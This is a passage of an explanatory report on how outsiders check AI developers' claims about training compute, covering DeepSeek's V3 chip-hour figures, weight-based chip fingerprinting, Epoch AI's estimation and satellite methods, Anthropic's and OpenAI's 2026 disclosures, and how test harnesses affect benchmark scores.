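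When Luna 9's signal vanished for four minutes after its landing the following year, Burke, his colleagues and Lovell all thought the probe had failed. Years later Nikolai Tolyarenko, who had been at the Soviet ground station, insisted that the silence was planned. Burke told Smithsonian magazine that this was "baloney". The radio record cannot settle the argument because it would look the same either way.

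Failed launches became easier to detect when the United States put infrared sensors in orbit. Pesavento describes how a satellite some 36,000 kilometres away recorded the failure of a giant Soviet Moon rocket in June 1971. The rocket never rose above about 17 kilometres, so a radio station in Iran could not have detected it. The satellite picked up the heat of the rocket's engines while it was on the launch pad and tracked it until the wreckage stopped burning.

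## DeepSeek's claim of a cheap training run

In December 2024 DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, China, released an open-weight language model called V3 and said it had cost $5.576 million to train. The figure attracted little public attention until January, when the company released R1, a version of V3 with extra training in step-by-step reasoning. Shares in Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, then fell by about 17 per cent. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, an American competitor, called the fall "baffling" in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*.

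### The cost of one run

DeepSeek counted the work in chip-hours, where one chip running for one hour is one chip-hour. The chips were H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives these figures:

| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
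| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text. DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion tokens for this stage (a token is a short word or part of a longer one). Post-training is the training that follows.

DeepSeek's figures are consistent with one another. The company reported 180,000 chip-hours for each trillion tokens, which comes to 2.664 million chip-hours for 14.8 trillion tokens. That would take 54 days on its 2,048 chips.

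DeepSeek used its own cluster, so the $2 per chip-hour was an assumed rental price. Directly after giving the total, DeepSeek stated that it excluded earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. Some of these experiments were large. For example, before using 8-bit arithmetic on V3, its engineers tested it by training two smaller models on about a trillion tokens. They also used an R1-series model in V3's post-training, and the 5,000 chip-hours reported for that stage were probably too few to include training the R1-series model.

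Many people repeated the figure without these limits. Amodei was responding to the claim that DeepSeek had done for $6 million what cost American companies billions. That claim compares one run with everything its competitors had spent. *LLMs4All* (2025), a survey of language models for academics, compares the $5.6 million with estimates of $50 million to $100 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4. This comparison is fairer, but the passage does not mention the experiments that the $5.6 million excludes.

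Bank of America called DeepSeek's claim "misleading" because it omitted research costs, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. The criticism applies better to coverage of the claim than to DeepSeek, which had disclosed the omission.

### The consistency check

An outsider can test the chip-hours by estimating how much arithmetic the run needed. The usual formula for language models is:

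training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

For each token, the model does about one multiplication and one addition with each active parameter, or 2 FLOP. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about 4 more FLOP per parameter.

V3 has 671 billion parameters, but only 37 billion of them are active for any one token. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that most of its parameters belong to groups called experts and each token passes through only a few of these groups. The sum is therefore:

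6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The 2.664 million chip-hours of pretraining equal about 9.6 billion chip-seconds, so each chip would have performed about 340 trillion operations a second. The H800's peak speed with 16-bit numbers, a common format for training, is about 990 trillion operations a second. Utilisation would therefore have been about 35 per cent, which is ordinary for a large run.

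Pretraining would have taken 1.8 million chip-hours at 50 per cent utilisation and 4.6 million at 20 per cent. At DeepSeek's price per chip-hour, this would cost between $3.7 million and $9.2 million. DeepSeek could also train somewhat faster because it did most of the multiplication with 8-bit numbers, which the H800 can process up to twice as fast as 16-bit numbers. Outsiders could have rejected a claim of only 400,000 chip-hours at once, since pretraining would take about 460,000 even at the chip's 8-bit peak.

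*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3's chip-hours with the 30.84 million that Meta reported for Llama 3.1 405B, about 11 times as many. Llama uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token, which is also about 11 times as many as V3 uses, and Meta trained it on a similar amount of text. The two companies therefore got about the same amount of work out of each chip-hour, and most of DeepSeek's saving came from V3's mixture-of-experts design, which anyone can see in the weights. Meta's figure is also self-reported, but Meta released Llama 3.1 five months before V3 and had no reason to make DeepSeek's figures look plausible.

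The check has a serious weakness: it tests only whether the numbers of tokens and chip-hours are consistent with each other. If DeepSeek had used twice as many of both, the utilisation would still be 35 per cent. The H100 has the same peak speed as the H800, so the calculation cannot show which chip DeepSeek used. A company could also use this formula to invent a believable number of chip-hours.

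*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates the amount of training text without relying on DeepSeek's count. It uses a rule of thumb that the most efficient amount is 20 tokens per parameter, which gives 13.4 trillion tokens for V3 and a prediction of about 2.5 million chip-hours. This is close to DeepSeek's figure, but developers often ignore the rule. For V4-Flash, a 284-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek released in 2026, the rule gives 5.7 trillion tokens, while DeepSeek reported 32 trillion.

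### What the weights confirm

| Part of the claim | DeepSeek's figure | Can outsiders confirm it? |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 671 billion | yes, by counting them |
| Active parameters | 37 billion | yes, from the weights and the published design |
| Tokens | 14.8 trillion | no |
| Chip-hours | 2.788 million | only that they suit the token count |
| Type of chip | H800 | only its generation, and only since November 2026 |
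| Price | $2 an hour | yes, by comparing it with market rents |
| Earlier experiments | no figure | no |

Amodei made much the same distinction in a footnote, writing that the size of the model is verifiable but the number of tokens is not. People who download V3 can also test its abilities, as government testers later did with DeepSeek's models.

DeepSeek wrote that it never had to restart the run from an earlier point. Nobody could disprove this from the weights, because they are only the end product of the run and would be identical even if the company had abandoned ten earlier runs.

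### How Anthropic's chief executive responded

Amodei took the $6 million "at face value" and praised DeepSeek's "genuine and impressive innovations". He disputed only the comparison with American spending. He wrote that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train 9 to 12 months earlier and was still clearly better than DeepSeek's model at some tasks, such as practical programming.

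He also argued that V3 was no great surprise. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given ability falls by a factor of about four each year. V3 was also less capable than the best American models, which he counted as another factor of two in cost. On that reasoning, V3 could have cost an eighth as much as American models from a year earlier and still have been on trend.

Amodei's acceptance of the figure deserves some weight because he was a competitor. But unlike William Pickering with Luna 1, he had no measurement of his own. He was also arguing for stricter controls on chip sales to China, and that argument was easier to make if DeepSeek's savings were unremarkable. His numbers were harder to check than DeepSeek's because he declined to give Sonnet's exact cost and Anthropic has never released Sonnet's weights.

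Amodei also cited a report that DeepSeek owned about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, a mix of H100s, H800s and H20s. The estimate came from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry. Amodei put the chips' cost at about $1 billion, but warned that he could not be certain the report was true. If it was, the 2,048 chips used for V3 were about 4 per cent of the total, and the whole stock could in theory have supplied V3's chip-hours in 56 hours. The $1 billion estimate does not conflict with the $5.6 million figure, which covers only one training run.

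In some interviews, Amodei had said that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s, and he corrected this in the essay. The mistake mattered because the United States had never allowed exports of the H100 to China, so DeepSeek would have had to get all of them illegally. Nvidia could legally sell H800s there until October 2023. To check how many of each chip DeepSeek had, an outsider would need purchase records or access to the data centres. V3's weights would not reveal this, because they contain no trace of chips that DeepSeek did not use to train the model.

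### The $294,000 model

In September 2025 DeepSeek published a peer-reviewed paper on R1 in *Nature* that gave the model's training cost as $294,000. DeepSeek built R1 on top of V3, and Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* explains that the $294,000 was in addition to the roughly $6 million spent earlier on V3. More precisely, the two runs together cost about $5.87 million, of which $294,000 is 5 per cent. The CTV News headline *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* presents the $294,000 as the cost of the model.

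Readers can check this total too. According to h5site's *China's AI Model Lands on Nature Cover!*, DeepSeek used 512 H800s for 198 hours to train R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner, and for 80 hours to train R1 itself:

512 chips × 278 hours × $2 = $284,672

The remaining $9,000 or so presumably paid for related work. TechSpot's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K* mentions only the 80 hours, which would have cost $82,000. HyperAI Super Neural's *DeepSeek‑R1 Costs $294K to Train, Hits Nature Cover* gives 648 chips instead of 512, which would raise the cost to $360,000. A reader could find both problems by multiplying, but could not check whether DeepSeek had reported its hours correctly.

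The journal's reviewers questioned the DeepSeek team and asked for more information, a much weaker check than inspecting the company's logs. In the published documents, DeepSeek acknowledged for the first time that it owned A100s, an older type of Nvidia chip, and had used them for early experiments with smaller models.

Nvidia confirmed that it had delivered the H800s before American restrictions took effect, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*. Nvidia has its own sales records, so this is better evidence than DeepSeek's word alone. But Nvidia had a strong interest in showing that it had obeyed the law. Outside estimates of V3's cost range from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars, according to the same article. The range is probably so wide because some estimates include research and hardware.

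### Training on competitors' answers

DeepSeek's critics also suspected that it had trained its models on answers from OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude, and so benefited from work that its competitors had paid for. Training one model on another's output is called distillation. It is a normal technique, and DeepSeek openly uses it with its own models. If the critics are right, the chip-hours DeepSeek reported for V3 could still be correct, but its account of how it made the model would be incomplete.

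Amodei took no position on this in his essay. In documents published with the *Nature* paper, DeepSeek denied that R1's success depended on competitors' outputs. In its model card for V4, the successor to V3, DeepSeek (2026) wrote that it gets pretraining data from the public internet and licensed collections. For later training, its staff prepare questions and answers "manually or automatically". An automatic method could well involve a language model, but the card does not name one. The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* reports that the V4 technical report does not name specific datasets either.

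Outsiders can look for signs of copying in a model's answers, such as the model calling itself ChatGPT. Such signs are weak evidence, because the web contains a lot of text that ChatGPT generated, and a developer can collect it without sending ChatGPT a question.

The American companies can search their own logs for accounts that send huge numbers of systematic questions. To prove the accusation, they would have to link those accounts to DeepSeek and then show that it trained on the answers. The first step depends on records that only the accuser holds and the second on records that only DeepSeek holds, so the public has to decide which company to believe.

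The US government took the complaints seriously anyway. China AI Dispatch's *The Week the Race Happened* reports that Michael Kratsios, a White House technology adviser, announced the first formal government response around the time of V4's release in April 2026.

### V4 and its chips

V4 came in two sizes. The table applies the same formula to both, using DeepSeek's figures.

| | V3 | V4-Flash | V4-Pro |
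|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 13 billion | 49 billion |
| Tokens | 14.8 trillion | 32 trillion | 33 trillion |
| Pretraining compute | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP | 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP |

V4-Pro's estimated training compute is just below the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. About one trillion more tokens would put it above the threshold, and so might including post-training, which the formula does not count. Outsiders cannot check the token count used in this estimate.

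DeepSeek's model card for V4 does not give the training cost, the chip-hours or the type of chip used. The introduction to the technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), has no cost table like the one for V3. Without the chip-hours, an outsider can estimate the size of the training run but has no reported figure to compare the estimate with.

In February 2026 a US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwell chips, the generation after Hopper, according to TBPN Digest's *Deepseek's next model reportedly trained on banned Nvidia Blackwell GPUs*. US companies may not export these chips to China without a licence. Intelligibberish's *DeepSeek Shuts Out Nvidia from V4 Model, Gives Huawei Weeks-Long Head Start* (2026) adds that US officials said the chips were in a data centre in Inner Mongolia. The news site The Information had already reported that DeepSeek was using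 thousands of chips that had reached China in pieces. Nvidia said this seemed "far-fetched", according to China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026).

None of them published technical evidence. In November 2026, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, found such evidence in the models' weights and published it in Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*.

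Before training begins, a program sets the model's weights to numbers that look random but follow entirely from a starting value, the seed. The chip divides this job among parallel threads, and the number of threads determines where each number goes. *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means* (Owen, 2026) gives the counts as 270,336 threads for Hopper chips such as the H800 and 303,104 or 311,296 for the two Blackwell layouts. Training changes most of the weights, but a few stay almost the same, such as those for words that never appeared in the training text. DePue's team tried seeds and thread counts until one combination reproduced the pattern in these weights. They then tested it on weights they had left out of the search.

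V3 matched Hopper, and both V4 models matched Blackwell. The team also tried the method on 24 models whose developers had named their hardware, and it gave the right answer every time. An AMD chip in an unusual configuration can produce the same layout as a Blackwell. The team ruled this out for V4-Flash because, at 377 points where the two makers' chips give different values, the weights matched Nvidia's value 363 times and never matched AMD's. They could not rule it out for V4-Pro, though they thought it very unlikely.

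The result for V3 supports DeepSeek's account of its hardware. But an H100 leaves the same pattern as an H800, so the test cannot show whether DeepSeek used banned chips for V3. The result for V4 supports only part of what the American officials said, because it identifies the chips that produced the starting numbers, and DeepSeek could in principle have trained the model on others.

The weights also cannot show where the chips were. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by China Money Network, pointed out that US export controls "restrict where a chip is shipped, not who uses it". A company in China could therefore have rented Blackwell chips in Malaysia over the internet. The claim about Inner Mongolia is still supported only by what the officials said.

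Trade statistics suggest that restricted chips reach China. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) found that the value of servers China records importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value Taiwan records exporting to China. China counts goods by where they were made, even if they arrive through another country. Servers from Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, which suggests they were AI machines. The statistics do not identify the buyers, so they are only weak evidence about DeepSeek.

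Unemployment Labs also estimated how many chips each run needed. Its estimate for V3 was 2,000 to 2,500, close to the 2,048 that DeepSeek reported. This agreement is limited evidence for DeepSeek's figure, because the method relies on DeepSeek's token count and assumes 35 per cent utilisation, the rate that follows from DeepSeek's own figures. The best estimate for V4-Pro was also 2,000 to 2,500 chips, but the full range was 750 to 6,000.

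At the $70,000 per chip that Unemployment Labs assumed, 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwells would cost $140 million to $175 million to buy. V3's $5.6 million was the price of renting chips for two months, so the two figures are not comparable. Amodei's estimate of $1 billion for 50,000 chips is $20,000 each, so buying the 2,048 chips used for V3 would have cost about $41 million.

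## Estimating the training runs of closed laboratories

DeepSeek published V3's size, token count and chip-hours, so outsiders could compare these figures with one another. The leading American AI companies usually publish none of these for their best models, and they keep the weights on their own computers. Outsiders have to estimate how much computing went into training such a model from indirect evidence, such as the company's chips, its prices and the model's test scores. Epoch AI, a research institute with a public database of AI models, publishes its estimates and methods.

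### Operations, chips and test scores

Epoch AI's staff prefer to count a run's operations from the model's parameters and training tokens, as outsiders did for V3. When a company reveals neither number, they turn to the hardware. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives the example of ImageGPT, an early image model from OpenAI. The company had reported about 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100, but not the number format or the utilisation. Epoch AI assumed 16-bit numbers, for which the V100's peak is 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP per second, and 30 per cent utilisation:

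2,500 chip-days × 86,400 seconds × 1.25 × 10^14 × 0.30 ≈ 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

Large training runs typically reach 30 to 50 per cent utilisation, so a wrong guess within that range changes the result by less than a factor of two.

If the company also says nothing about its hardware, Epoch AI can estimate training compute from benchmark scores. Its staff collect models whose developers reported enough to calculate their training compute. For each benchmark, they fit a curve relating score to compute and read off how much compute would normally produce the closed model's score. They do this for many benchmarks, test the curves on scores left out of the fitting, and account for anything they know about the company's chips.

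The method assumes that the closed developer gets as much ability out of each operation as the developers of the comparison models did. If its algorithms are three times as efficient, the estimate will be three times too high. For the leading models of 2024, Epoch AI reduced this problem by using only comparison models that were roughly as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family or more so. It also warns against using these estimates to study how ability depends on compute, because they are based on an assumed relationship between the two.

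Epoch AI gives each entry one of three labels. Each label stands for a range that should contain the true value 90 per cent of the time.

| Label | Range around the estimate | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | a third to 3 times | the developer reported everything, or everything except utilisation |
| Likely | a tenth to 10 times | an important detail is missing, such as the number format |
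| Speculative | 1/31 to 31 times | hardware and running time are themselves guesses |

Epoch AI's confidence label describes the least certain of an entry's figures for compute, parameters and data, so the compute figure may be more certain than the label suggests. OpenAI's GPT-4 is in the lowest class because Epoch AI had only second-hand reports of its hardware and training time. If an estimate of 10^26 FLOP is labelled speculative, the true figure could be anywhere from about 3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^27.

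### Price and speed of service

A closed model's users can see what the company charges and how quickly the answers appear. Both depend partly on the model's size.

Size affects speed because the chips have to read every active parameter from memory for each token they produce. Eight H100s can together read about 27 trillion bytes a second. If a model has 450 billion active parameters, stored in one byte each, the chips can read them all about 60 times a second, so one user would get at most about 60 tokens a second. A user who measures 100 tokens a second can infer that the model is smaller or that the company has raised the limit, perhaps by spreading the model over more chips or by producing several tokens from each reading.

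A model's size affects its price because the model performs about 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token. An outsider who guesses the company's profit margin can work back from the price to the cost of serving, and from that to the number of parameters. Vladimir Nesov did this for some of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 models. In a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, he explained how he changed his guess after Anthropic released new information in December 2026.

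The table compares his two guesses. The serving costs are based on a chip that has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second and rents for $2 an hour. The training compute is calculated with the formula used for V3.

| | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Utilisation when serving users | 60 to 70% | about 40% |
| Cost of serving a million tokens | about $1.10 | about $1.25 |
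| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Training compute | 3 × 10^26 FLOP | 7 × 10^25 FLOP |

An outsider who does not know the company's margin could not tell these two serving costs apart, yet the training compute differs by a factor of four. A factor of two comes from the number of tokens per parameter, which the outsider cannot infer from the price. The other factor of two comes from the model's size. An error in size produces a larger error in the compute estimate, because developers usually train larger models on more text. At a fixed number of tokens per parameter, a model twice as large needs four times the compute.

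### A worked example

Suppose that a company has 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, and uses all of them for 90 days at 35 per cent utilisation:

100,000 × 10^15 × 7.8 million seconds × 0.35 ≈ 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP

An outsider would be unsure of most of these inputs. The company may have kept many of its chips for experiments and serving users, and it does not usually announce when a run began. The table varies one input at a time, then all three together.

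| Input | Low value | Result (FLOP) | High value | Result (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilisation | 25% | 1.9 × 10^26 | 45% | 3.5 × 10^26 |
| Share of chips used | 30% | 8 × 10^25 | 100% | 2.7 × 10^26 |
| Running time | 45 days | 1.4 × 10^26 | 120 days | 3.6 × 10^26 |
| All three | | 3 × 10^25 | | 5 × 10^26 |

The highest result is 16 times the lowest. The share of chips used contributes the most to this spread, and utilisation, which engineers discuss most, contributes the least. The first calculation assumed that the company used every chip, so correcting the share can only lower the estimate.

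The three inputs are unlikely to all be at the same extreme. If their errors are independent and the three ranges are equally reliable, the combined range narrows to roughly 5 × 10^25 to 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP. The outsider still could not tell whether the run had passed 10^26 FLOP.

The example takes the number of chips as given, but for a real company that number is an estimate too.

### Data centres from above

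A building full of AI chips is hard to hide because it needs a substation, rows of backup generators and a lot of cooling equipment, usually outside or on the roof. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its researchers find such buildings in satellite images and then look for permits. Diesel generators pollute the air, so a data centre in the United States normally needs an air quality permit. The permit documents list the number of generators and their power.

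The cooling equipment shows how much electricity the computers can use, because nearly all of that electricity turns into heat. Epoch AI's researchers used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to work out how cooling capacity depends on features such as the number and diameter of the fans. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, they counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Their model gave a capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW), almost exactly what they calculated from the water flow in a permit.

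They can then estimate the number of chips from the power. Epoch AI's figures for a server with eight H100s, plus 14 per cent for other computing equipment, come to about 1.45 kilowatts per chip. The 100,000 chips in the worked example would need about 145 megawatts if they were H100s. Epoch AI expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth 80 per cent of the time, so an outsider might estimate anywhere from 71,000 to 140,000 chips for that building.

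That error range may be too optimistic. The cooling model's estimates were between 77 and 118 per cent of the other figures the researchers had for comparison, but they had adjusted the model using those same sites. The model can also be badly wrong if they misidentify the equipment. For Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, it gave 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size, because they had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of chips with no obvious fans outside.

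The researchers compare several sources where they can. For OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, they had six estimates of each building's power, from 139 to 190 MW, and chose 147 MW. They seldom know which chips a building holds, so they usually infer the type from what its owner was buying about three months earlier.

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle first in November, with about 1,037 MW for computing. By early December, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent range of 30 to 79 per cent. Estimates go out of date quickly because the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

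Satellite images can also contradict a company's claims. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images of a data centre in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, with announcements by its builder, Khazna. Khazna said in October 2024 that construction had begun, and an image from the day before showed disturbed ground. In April 2025 it said the steel structures were complete, but an image taken 18 days earlier showed bare ground where part of the building would stand, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but its opening date also slipped, from the third quarter of 2025 to December 2026 for the first phase.

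At xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, Tennessee, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines in April 2025, when the company had permission for 15. FAS reports that xAI began removing the extra turbines after public complaints. Epoch AI's method estimated the site's power at 200 to 500 MW, and the published figure was 300 MW. The FAS study is not a fully independent test of the method, because its author had worked on Epoch AI's project.

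### Training or serving users

These observations give an upper limit on how much computing a company could have done, but that limit can be far above the actual amount. If New Carlisle were filled with H100s, it would hold about 710,000. At 35 per cent utilisation, they could perform 1.9 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days and reach 10^26 FLOP in less than five. This limit applies only to a run at a single site, and a company could in principle divide the work among several.

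A data centre looks much the same from above whatever its chips are doing. Epoch AI notes that companies may use the same sites to experiment on models, train them and run them for users. FAS found that satellite images are better for tracking construction than for tracking activity afterwards, when the main visible signs may be parked cars. Electricity figures would help somewhat. Epoch AI reports that sites typically use an average of 60 to 80 per cent of their capacity, because of idle time and maintenance. But a monthly total would not identify the model or show how much of the electricity went into training it.

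Outsiders may not know whose model is being trained at a data centre, because AI companies rent chips from cloud companies such as Amazon and Oracle, and the terms for a given site are often secret. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* presents estimates of the computing capacity that five leading developers use, based on financial filings, power disclosures and data-centre research. Each total combines the capacity used for research, training and serving users, and only the developer has the records to separate them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes the allocation of compute among the figures it proposes to report.

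### Anthropic's correction

Estimates of this kind are rarely checked against a true figure. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 FLOP. Public estimates had typically been too high.

Another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, made the same points on X. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), he added that many of the models had used far less. backslashN's post mentions a clarification that the figure includes the later stages of training.

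Neither man gave a figure for any particular model. Nesov points out that "most" is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26. The outsiders' accuracy is also hard to judge. An estimate of 2 × 10^26 for a run that used 8 × 10^25 is too high, but within the factor of three that Epoch AI allows for its most reliable entries.

The direction of the errors is more informative than their size, because random errors would have made about half of the estimates too low. A tendency to overestimate suggests that outsiders shared a wrong assumption, probably that Anthropic needed as much compute as earlier developers to reach a given ability. Kaplan wrote that better algorithms had dominated recent gains in ability. Nesov guesses that the newest improvements alone are equivalent to about three times as much compute. If that is right and the comparison models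 lacked these improvements, an estimate from benchmark scores would be about three times too high.

But the correction comes from the developer itself, and Anthropic released no chip-hours, parameter counts or token counts with it. Outsiders can therefore check it even less than they could check DeepSeek's figures for V3. Nesov's revised guess does not confirm it, because he chose his new numbers to fit what Anthropic had said.

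Anthropic had mixed interests in making this statement. California and New York use 10^26 FLOP as a threshold for extra safety duties, and a company with models just below it might prefer not to draw attention to the gap. McCandlish instead repeated Anthropic's proposal to lower the threshold to 10^25, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He said this would probably affect Anthropic more than most other developers, and that publishing the information put Anthropic at a competitive disadvantage. This makes the statement more believable, but the statement also advertises Anthropic's efficiency. McCandlish said the company believed it trained more efficiently than its competitors, although it could not see their data.

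If the statement is true, it matters for counts of large training runs as well as for the estimates for Claude. Epoch AI has projected that tens to hundreds of models will have been trained with more than 10^26 FLOP by 2030. Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding that figure in a single run. If so, a count of large runs would miss some of the most capable models.

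### OpenAI's loss record

Two weeks before Anthropic's statement, OpenAI published a record of how well its models predict text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argued that developers should use such figures as a shared yardstick, though he acknowledged that the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position.

The measure is pretraining loss, which describes a model before it learns to follow instructions or solve problems step by step. Raschka (2026) explains it in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and notes the probability it assigns to "chocolate". The loss for that word is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, so a probability of 50 per cent gives 0.69 and 25 per cent gives 1.39. The tester then averages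 the loss over every token in a text.

OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training data. The table shows some of the results, as 机器之心 reports them. The last column converts each loss into a typical probability for the correct token.

| Model | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 42% |
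| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 47% |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 48% |

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, analysed the record two days later. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the losses, leaving out the unreleased model. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. The ratio is uncertain because so few models came after the change, and 机器之心 gives METR's range as roughly 4 to 10.

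The cause of the change is less clear. *gw's Shortform* (LessWrong, 2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years and then applied two years of research at once, on chips it had not yet fully used. If so, the line is steep because OpenAI was catching up, and it may not stay steep. Raschka wanted to see the same losses plotted against training compute. Without that plot, outsiders cannot separate the effect of larger runs from that of better methods, so they cannot work out from the losses how much compute OpenAI used.

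Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, raises some problems with the measurement. The sample was small, and OpenAI may not have corrected for a new way of dividing text into tokens that it introduced with GPT-4o. That omission could not have caused a break in 2026, but it could have exaggerated the ratio, because longer tokens are harder to predict and would have hidden some of the earlier progress. The mix of training text could also matter. If OpenAI trained its newer models on more code, their loss would fall faster on code than on other text.

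### Reanalysing a developer's figures

METR is independent of OpenAI, but its researchers started from 13 numbers that OpenAI had chosen and measured, so their analysis is not an outside measurement. The researchers could check whether those numbers supported OpenAI's conclusions, and someone else could repeat the fit and get the same slopes. They could not tell from the numbers whether OpenAI had measured the losses correctly, left out models that did not fit, or accidentally trained on some of the test code. Similarly, a careful reader in January 1959 could have plotted Luna 1's path from the positions Moscow announced and found a reasonable orbit without receiving any signal from the probe.

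To measure the losses themselves, outsiders would need the test code and the models as they were right after pretraining. The code is private, and OpenAI normally gives users models that have been trained further. But anyone can calculate the loss of DeepSeek's models on a text they choose.

Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's losses. According to 机器之心, they fell from 0.313 for the first Claude in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. In 2026 they fell from 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April to 0.225 for an unreleased model in November. They fell by 0.018 a year in the first period and 0.043 a year in the second, so Anthropic's progress also sped up, though by much less than OpenAI's. The agreement between the two companies' results is some evidence that the speedup was not just a quirk of OpenAI's test, but Anthropic, like OpenAI, measured its own models.

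The two sets of losses are not directly comparable. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word, which lowers the loss per token. For example, if two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 90, the one that divides the passage into 100 tokens has a loss of 0.90 per token and the one that divides it into 150 has a loss of 0.60.

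Outsiders can compare the record with the scores of released models. GPT-4.5 has a lower pretraining loss than OpenAI's o3 (0.876 against 0.902), but it also scores lower on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks (137 against 149). Pretraining loss does not measure what o3 gained from its later training. METR also found that scores on the index had not accelerated in 2026 nearly as much as the fall in loss had.

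On 5 December METR's researchers suggested a reason for the gap between OpenAI's perplexity and the capability measures. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes it as a hypothesis in a lightly reviewed note. Models may differ in how much they benefit from writing longer answers, so a model that predicts text better need not improve as much on benchmarks. Outsiders could test this part of the explanation without OpenAI's code by giving released models the same problems with different limits on answer length.

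## Testing capability claims on models that outsiders can use

Once a company has released a model, outsiders can measure its abilities themselves. Epoch AI does this with FrontierMath, a benchmark of several hundred hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes the current procedure. The model receives one problem at a time, can reason at length and run its own code, and then submits a short program that produces its answer. A correct answer earns one point, and a wrong or missing answer earns nothing. The model can read and write up to a million tokens in total on each problem, but it has to submit an answer after 660,000.

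The developer supplies only the model, so the test is mostly an outside measurement, though there is the usual doubt about which version of a closed model the company is serving. The tester's choices can also change the score a great deal.

### Choices that change a score

A model's score depends partly on the harness, the tools and instructions that a tester puts around the model. In 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit organisation that publishes puzzle benchmarks, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* that the model scored 63 per cent with the standard harness and 99.9 per cent with a more powerful one. Both scores are correct, but the lower one is fairer for comparing models under equal conditions, and the higher one is a better guide to what a well-equipped user could achieve.

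Testers also decide how many attempts to allow. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, then:

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem in 10 per cent of attempts has a 57 per cent chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts. A company could report either figure, and a reader who does not know the number of attempts cannot convert one into the other.

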